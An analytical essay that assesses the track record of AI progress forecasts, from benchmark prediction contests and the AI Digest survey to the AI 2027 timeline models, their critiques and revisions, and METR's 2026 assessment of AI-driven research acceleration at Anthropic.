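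The trend to extrapolate is also unclear. The best score on MATH was 6.9% in August 2021 and 50.3% at the end of June 2022. A straight line through those two points passes 100%, an impossible score, within about another year. A line drawn the day before the second result would have been almost flat. A sensible curve lies somewhere between the two, but choosing it takes judgment.

The nearest thing to a comparison on AI alone concerns the inputs to AI progress. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* sets the tournament's forecasts beside Epoch AI's extrapolations of past growth in spending on training runs and in algorithmic efficiency. The participants expected much slower growth in both. The 90% ranges for experts and for superforecasters did not overlap Epoch AI's 80% range.

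The extrapolation looks more accurate than the participants' forecasts so far, at least on algorithms, since recent estimates put the improvement at about threefold a year. But the comparison is weaker because Epoch AI used data from 2023, which the participants didn't have, and because some of the later measurements that favour the extrapolation are Epoch AI's own.

### Steinhardt's benchmarks

The tournament's participants already had evidence that forecasters could underestimate AI progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Hypermind's forecasters predicted a top score of 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%, far outside their 90% range. They predicted 57.1% on MMLU, and the best model got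 67.5%. Their forecast was also a little too low on a video-recognition test, but too high on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures.

The 50.3% score on MATH came from Google's Minerva model, and the result was published on the day the question closed. Had it appeared a day later, the answer would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. AI scores often rise in jumps, so the answer to a question about one date can depend on when a company publishes. The timing is a better excuse for the forecasters' central estimate than for their range, which left almost no room for a jump.

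Steinhardt had thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were too aggressive, so he did worse than the forecasters he was evaluating. In July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the score on MATH reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning that he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The score on MMLU reached 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. Both forecasts were good, and the Metaculus crowd did slightly better.

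His reasoning is more informative than his two correct forecasts. Before the deadline, he listed ways researchers might improve scores on MATH, such as better prompting and more training on mathematics, and guessed how many points each would add. He thought a total gain of about 14 points was easy to imagine, and the actual gain was about 18 or 19. He later attributed much of it to causes on his list, but he had forgotten that bigger models would also train on more data. Extrapolating from past scores can't replicate this practitioner's way of forecasting, but the method takes a great deal of knowledge to produce one number for one year.

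Steinhardt ranked himself and Metaculus first, then the tournament's AI experts, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last. The places of the experts and superforecasters were provisional because the tournament had asked about 2024 rather than 2023, so he used the latest Metaculus forecast for 2024 in place of the answer. The superforecasters had given only a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed a certain level, while Metaculus users gave 25%. For the equivalent MMLU level, Metaculus users gave 50%. At the levels to which the experts had given 5%, Metaculus users gave 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. These figures are also too high for the experts to have been well calibrated, but the gap is smaller.

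Metaculus was thus both a contestant and the judge, although the experts and superforecasters later ranked in the same order in the tournament's own results. The ranking also covers only two benchmarks. One commenter, who had forecast for both Hypermind and the tournament, skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result many months before the public did. The contest may therefore have left out forecasts from the best-informed people.

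Sarma and colleagues interpret these results as showing that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year. I am more cautious. Steinhardt's poor opinion of experts in the first year came from informal conversations and his own surprise, while the second year's forecasts came from different experts, who had entered a formal contest that rewarded accuracy. Steinhardt himself suspects that effort explains much of the improvement, and that experts who volunteer forecasts may also be better at forecasting.

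Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. An analysis by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress found that the crowd was neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall, since the true values were spread evenly across its forecast distributions.

### 421 forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025 for the website AI Digest. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior and worried. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were the sort of people whose views on timelines others tend to distrust, although they weren't a cross-section of experts.

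At almost the same time, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used an explicit statistical model to predict January 2026 scores on three of the same benchmarks. A straight line first predicts a language model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one, from its release date. An S-shaped curve then predicts the benchmark score from that rating. Tested on 38 earlier language models, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for leading models, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates.

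| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Pimpale and colleagues' model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
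| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | – | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | – | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | – | About 0.6% |

The model's forecast was slightly closer than the median human forecast on SWE-Bench Verified and Cybench, but much further off on RE-Bench. It was at a disadvantage on RE-Bench because Pimpale and colleagues had no public results from carefully tuned agents on that benchmark. They also warned that the model might be too conservative because it did not account for the new practice of letting AI compute for longer before answering. Many of the human forecasters did account for this, which gave them an advantage over the model, and some cited it as a reason for forecasting high scores. Three questions are too few to settle which method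 is better.

Some of the median forecasts were only slightly more accurate than assuming that already published scores would not change. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified and about 24% on FrontierMath. Someone who saw that news and predicted no further change on SWE-Bench would have been off by 9.2 points, compared with 7.1 for the median forecast. The median forecast did much better on FrontierMath, where it was off by less than one point and the no-change forecast would have been off by 17.

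Among the benchmarks, the forecasts were least accurate on Cybench. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and found two likely causes of the error. Some respondents thought the tasks sounded hard and didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others reasoned that a company would hesitate to publish a high score on a hacking test because it would attract scrutiny.

Respondents missed by even more on revenue, partly because the question gave them an outdated starting figure. It put OpenAI's revenue at $4.7 billion, the figure from August 2024, but by the end of that year the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent had in effect multiplied the starting figure by 3.4. Applying the same growth rate to the correct figure gives $21.8 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for about 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue grew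 almost fivefold in a year. Even Cotra, who finished third of the 421 respondents, predicted only about $17 billion, although she was too optimistic about almost every benchmark.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. The low forecast on weapons accounts for most of the error. Many respondents had argued that AI wouldn't invent truly new threats, which seems to have been right, but OpenAI's definition also covered helping people with only basic training.

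The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the respondents' forecasts as about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. This suggests that benchmarks may be a poor guide to revenue and public concern. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters misjudged real-world effects partly because they had little good data to extrapolate from.

### Ranges that can't all be right

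A median forecast can be accurate even when most of the individual forecasters are far too confident. Carlini (2025), an AI security researcher, showed this overconfidence without waiting for any outcomes. He asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and for many of the questions he requested a range that they were 90% confident would contain the answer.

One question was what share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming competition. Nine in ten of the forecasters' ranges should contain the answer, and anyone unsure could have answered "between 0% and 100%". But the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer lies inside more than half of them. For example, a range of 20% to 40% and a range of 70% to 90% can't both contain the answer.

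Carlini found the same overconfidence across all the questions, both among people who expected mass unemployment and among people who thought language models were a fad. Some respondents set the top of their range for 2027 below a level that he thought AI had probably already reached when they answered. His respondents were self-selected readers with nothing at stake, so professionals might do better. But Steinhardt noticed overconfidence in the tournament's AI experts too. Their median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, close to his 80.7%, but they gave only a 5% chance to scores above 95%, while he gave that chance to scores above 97.5%.

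### Cotra's 24 hours

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year that started from trend lines, so we can see what her judgment added. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra forecast 169, which just extends the trend. The best score in November was 174.

For METR's 50% time horizon, extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by the end of December. Cotra suspected that progress had become faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In early March Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

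Cotra had evidence beyond the headline number. METR's set included 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. Agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as a C compiler. She doubted that such systems would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks ten months later.

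If METR's November figure of about a working week means 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low by about 0.7 doublings, and 100 hours is too high by about 1.3. The January forecast was closer, and its range just about covered the result, although the episode is usually told only as a case of a careful forecaster underestimating AI. These comparisons are rough because METR had changed its tasks, and stronger models released in November could still raise the year's final figure.

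Judgment moved the forecast in the right direction both times, but by too little in January and probably by too much in March. Extrapolating with Greenblatt's 135-day doubling time gives 38 hours, which would have been more accurate than either forecast, though nobody in January could be sure that the recent rate was the right one.

Experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel made a larger error in the spring. Most of the rise they predicted in the 80% horizon for the whole year had already happened before the survey closed.

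Cotra also made ten predictions without extrapolating from a trend line. She chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and five with about a 20% chance, so she expected five successes. By mid-August, according to *Hurtling through 2026* on her blog Planned Obsolescence, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that summer's mathematical olympiad. It had probably made a passable visual novel and had arguably done mathematics good enough for a leading journal. There was no known example of AI organising a wedding for 100 guests.

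Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics far ahead of schedule and logistics roughly on time. The scoring is uncertain because she relied heavily on two AI models and several verdicts were matters of opinion. She also noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. For that reason she didn't automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, such as the full automation of AI research, which she had given a 10% chance in 2026.

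### From next year's scores to the date of AGI

All of these forecasts covered periods of a few months to about three years. Sarma and colleagues recommend running many more contests of this kind, on milestones 6 to 24 months away, and using the results to decide how much weight to give each type of forecaster on longer-term questions. This assumes that accuracy on short-term questions carries over to longer-term ones, which they doubt.

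The most accurate forecasters on the tournament's 38 resolved questions did not share a view of the distant future. If they had, that view would have gained some credibility. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100, and none was statistically significant.

This finding compares accuracy on one set of questions with opinions on another, and nobody yet knows which of those opinions are right. It therefore doesn't prove that short-range skill is useless for long-range questions, though people sometimes read it that way. Skill could still carry over among forecasters who disagree, as long as more of the good ones turn out to be right about 2100 than wrong. The finding does mean that the record so far can't be used to decide which side is right. It also concerns the risk of catastrophe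 rather than the date of AGI, and someone could expect AGI in 2030 and think it quite safe.

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate, and Epoch AI found that the later group's slight advantage wasn't statistically significant. Nine in ten respondents expected the milestone by 2040, so the survey mostly compared people who said 2028 with people who said 2035. It provides little evidence on whether someone who says 2070 is better or worse at predicting next year.

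Accuracy on benchmark forecasts might also never separate the two camps. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027 and whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued for several decades. Much of their disagreement is about how far a high benchmark score brings AI toward replacing workers. Two people who disagree in this way could make identical forecasts for every test in the survey and still be decades apart on AGI.

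Questions about revenue or finished work would better separate the slower view from the faster one, since someone who thinks benchmarks overstate usefulness should expect revenue and finished work to lag behind benchmark scores. AI revenue in 2025 counts somewhat against the slower view because it grew faster than even this optimistic group had expected. But a company can earn a lot from AI that helps workers without being close to AI that replaces them.

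Coefficient Giving's analysis found no strong evidence that Metaculus did worse on AI questions roughly two years ahead than on those less than a year ahead. This is mildly encouraging for a forecast of 2028, but it gives little reason to trust a forecast of 2045, which looks much further ahead than the questions tested.

One of the tournament questions that resolve in 2030 asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he has, the experts will gain more than three bits on the superforecasters, a large lead for a single question. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will gain about an eighth of a bit, which is too little to settle which group was right.

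## The judgment inside timeline models

A forecast can be fully quantitative and still consist largely of opinion, as the record of the best-known timeline model of 2025 shows. The model accompanied *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which described month by month how AI companies might automate their own research during 2027 and soon build machines that surpass people at everything. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their medians were somewhat later. The calculations behind the date fill about 300 lines of code that anyone can rerun, and the model's builders have revised them in public since its release.

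### From a trend to a date

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. It must also be efficient enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

Their simpler method extends the trend in METR's 80% time horizon. They took the starting point of 15 minutes straight from METR. METR's data gave a doubling time of 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024, and another test gave 2.5 months, so they had to choose a value and settled on 4.5 months.

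They also had to decide what time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland thought it would need to handle real projects of about six months, then raised this to ten years of working time because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months.

Finally, they had to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that growth would be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. They argued mainly that a person who can do a one-month task needs few new skills to do a two-month task, while going from one-day to two-day tasks is a bigger step. The table shows how long the trend takes to go from 15 minutes to each threshold.

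| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 9.9 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

With Lifland's threshold, the choice of shape alone moves the date by three years.

The model then adds feedback from AI-assisted research. Lifland guessed that research on algorithms would run 8.5 times as fast by the time a superhuman coder arrived, and Jurkovic guessed 5.5. The speed-up grows over time, so the forecast also depends on the path between today's value and the final one. For a speed-up that starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, Lifland and Jurkovic intended the halfway value to be 1.87, but a bug in their code made it 3.06. They disclosed the bug in December 2025 and estimated that it had moved the median by about nine months.

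Lifland put more weight on a second method, which starts when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. It then adds up the months needed to cross a series of gaps between that benchmark and real work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own guesses for the same model. The figures are median guesses, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
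|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Company-specific work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Resulting median date** | **2028** | **2027** | **2032** |

Lifland and Jurkovic had better data for the first row and for cost and speed than for the other gaps, which they estimated much less rigorously. The three forecasts roughly agree on the first row, where FutureSearch was the most optimistic. FutureSearch's later date comes from the other six rows, which add up to about 25 months for Lifland, 17 for Jurkovic and 62 for FutureSearch. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at listing such gaps, because they keep discovering new ones after AI has crossed the old ones. The "anything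 else" row is meant to allow for this, but forecasters have to judge for themselves how large it should be.

All three then adjusted the median after considering politics, the economy and other things the model left out. Lifland moved it to 2030, Jurkovic to 2028 and FutureSearch to 2033. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

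### titotal's critique

Many readers had taken the forecast for something firmer. The blogger titotal went through the code and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), which concentrates on the faster-than-exponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less time, then *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

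This never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* is, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. The starting point and the threshold then hardly matter. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Late in the curve, the horizon grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, and it is hard to think what could happen in an AI company in that time to cause such growth.

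As titotal accepts, a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years. But there should be a reason to prefer this curve, and one of the original reasons counted against it. Lifland and Jurkovic had noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and took this as a sign of faster growth. They withdrew the argument because shrinking delays bring release dates closer together, which makes progress look faster than it is.

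titotal also found that a curve displayed in the document played no part in the simulation. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would match the best humans in 2026. The code used each forecaster's own range instead. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland said the fit had "informed" these ranges, but a reader could easily have thought that it produced them.

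The broadest criticism is that the data are consistent with very different futures. METR's chart had 11 data points at the time, and titotal drew six curves that arguably fit them, given a plausible excuse for ignoring the points that fit poorly.

| Story | Horizon reaches 1.5 months | Horizon reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% quicker than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The AI 2027 curve with Jurkovic's settings | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
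| The fast trend of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

Eighteen months later, the first two stories have proved wrong. They required an 80% horizon of about 240 hours by mid-2026, but METR measured about three hours that May. METR's long-run trend was too slow, since doubling every seven months from 15 minutes gives only one hour by then. The two middle stories are still possible, and their dates for the longer threshold are two years apart.

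### "Least bad"

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had shared widely as AI 2027's prediction did not represent the model's typical output, but they disagreed that a forecaster should leave out whatever the data can't settle. If AI will speed up AI research, leaving that effect out of a model is also a guess, because it assumes the effect is zero.

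RE-Bench is a good example for their side. A curve fitted to the scores alone levels off at about 0.5, but people had already written solutions that score 1.0, so the fit was wrong and correcting it took outside knowledge. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* likewise argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also called their model the "least bad" available and challenged critics to build a better one. titotal declined, arguing that any alternative would also be shaky and would encourage overconfidence. Both positions are reasonable, but knowing that a model is the least bad available doesn't help readers decide how much weight to give its dates. When a forecast depends mostly on guesses, the model mainly helps readers see what its builders believe and whether those beliefs are consistent. That is useful, and it let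 titotal find the errors, which would have been impossible with a date from an interview. But such a forecast is still much weaker evidence than a trend that several outsiders could extend with the same result.

### Grading the scenario

The AI 2027 scenario made many predictions for 2025, which AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked in February. For each measured quantity, the graders compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, so events took roughly one and a half times as long.

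AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. AI's speed-up of research was also behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting level. The graders judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

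Even this grade depends on the graders' choices. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The graders preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they considered less important. On time horizons, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the widely shared graph, which contained an error. The graders rightly reported both figures, but someone who wanted AI 2027 to look right or wrong could have reported only the one that suited them.

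At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

By then the forecasters had changed the model several times. In May 2025 Lifland gave more weight to diminishing returns, the tendency of each improvement to take more research than the last. Together with some smaller changes, this moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon method and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the other.

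A new version, the AI Futures Model, followed in December. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides progress into three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. In the second, it comes to match the best human researchers at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, it improves itself without human help. The first stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. This milestone is less demanding than the superhuman coder.

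With Lifland's median settings, the old time-horizon method predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicted one in December 2031. Nearly all of this five-year difference came from rethinking the model rather than from what AI had done in the meantime. In the new model, AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated, which added about two years. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did treating the computing power needed for experiments as a limit. Revised settings added the last year, including 0.6 years from slower measured progress.

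The result still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, switching to plain exponential growth moved the forecast for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. Both forecasters again adjusted the output by hand. Lifland moved it from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data. Kokotajlo added a year, but he wrote that his intuition clashed with the model and that he was mostly going with the model. A model built partly from a forecaster's guesses can change the forecaster's mind because few people can work out in their heads what a dozen guesses jointly imply.

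In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's revised tasks and three new models had shown faster growth, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential trend, cutting the threshold to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. The change was justified if Opus 4.6 was more useful than he would have expected from its time horizon, because he would then have learned that a shorter horizon is enough. If he was impressed because its horizon was long, he counted the same evidence twice, since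 that horizon had already gone into the trend. His update gives only "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6" as the reason. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), written the same month, moved its median only from 2032 to 2031.

### New anchors in August

The forecasters knew that the threshold was a weak point. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set it, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how much faster engineers work with AI than without it. They preferred uplift and offered a version with only three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The wait is then

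5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028.

This is easier to argue about than a curve that goes to infinity, but the first input, the current uplift from AI, is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because enthusiastic users of AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 in a survey. Changing only this input from 1.2 to 4 moves the forecast from May 2029 to September 2027, 20 months earlier.

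The three methods gave similar dates, and Lifland and colleagues found this "somewhat encouraging". It would be more encouraging if different people had set the inputs for each method. All three also use the same projection of computing power and algorithms, so an error in that projection would affect all three dates.

The final forecasts for the automated coder, which assume that companies go as fast as they can, still differed widely:

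| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three people work together, share a model and read the same evidence, yet their 90% dates are 40 years apart. They also revised their estimate of how fast events were moving to between 70% and 90% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario.

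### The November surprise

Less than three months later, METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even their most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

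All the forecasters now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters supported the new date with several simple models and a modified version of their main model.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
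|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if AI can keep improving through software alone | During 2027 |
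| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods use METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic, so they would be wrong together if Anthropic were unusual or its staff overrated the help they get. The same is true of the forecasts that many outsiders changed that month. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects these outsiders' reactions to the METR report, along with those of many sceptics.

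The last row deserves particular suspicion. The forecasters ran the old model with many combinations of settings and kept only the runs that matched the inferred speed-up. This method is sound if the truth is somewhere among the runs, but fewer than one run in 25 matched, and those may have matched for the wrong reasons if the model lacks something important. Also requiring the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the date later. The factor of 1.7 is uncertain too, because METR said it would not be surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues explored why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

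### Learning, overfitting or false precision

A forecast that moves later and then earlier again can still be sound. People who use evidence well should change their minds, but they shouldn't be able to predict in which direction, because they should already have made any change they expect. Kokotajlo fell slightly short of this standard in December 2025, when he wrote that he had private information and expected his next revision to be toward somewhat earlier dates. His next revisions and Lifland's did move earlier, which suggests that both had reacted too slowly.

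Readers can also check the size of the changes. If a forecaster's probabilities are coherent, the squared changes between now and the outcome should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current probability. Suppose that in August Lifland gave an automated coder a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and in November he raised it to 60%. The expected total from August onward was 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and this one jump accounts for all of it, since 0.4² = 0.16. A good forecaster who receives startling news can make one jump of that size, but several in a row would mean that the earlier probabilities had been too confident.

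Forecasters did learn, but better modelling did not always produce better dates. Fixing the bug and adding diminishing returns both improved the model, and both lowered its estimate of AI's effect on research before full automation. If METR's estimate is right, the actual effect was larger than the revised model allowed. The original errors may have partly offset something the model was missing, so removing them made its dates worse.

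Forecasters who adjust a model's settings after each surprise risk overfitting, because a model with enough settings can match whatever has just happened. The best protection is to score the predictions each version made before its builders revised it. The August version failed its first big test within three months, which was unusually easy to see because the forecasters published the probability themselves.

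The false precision comes mainly from how people read the results. The modelers published ranges decades wide, but readers remember "2027". Debating July versus September makes little sense when one coding error shifted the date by nine months. The filtered model's median of February 2027 can at least be tested soon. But the forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if AI companies do slow down, a missed date will prove very little.

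## What insiders know and what biases them

When someone at an AI company gives an early date for AGI, they may be drawing on private data or on intuition trained by years of work. They may also be confident for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as owning shares in the company. Outsiders usually can't tell which, but in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR examine a large amount of its private data.

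### What METR saw at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published the findings on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

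Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, metrics from training runs, and forecasts of a future model's metrics. METR also interviewed about fifteen employees, but did not ask to try the unreleased models. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one of the most useful facts was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. METR could use these dates to put models that the public never saw on the same timeline as the released ones.

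The main evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores on that index rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Growth after October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, with fewer unreleased models | About 1.7 times |
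| Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the index alone can't rule out that the pace hardly changed. The figure for all developers is lower, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes the later growth look faster.

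METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If the speed of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, and the speed without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, the figure that led Lifland and colleagues to revise their forecasts.

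The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now let them try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

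That judgment is more credible because METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work, and kept control of its methods and conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration. An evaluator who changes their mind after seeing the data is more convincing than one who finds what they expected. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the hidden pages may not contain proof.

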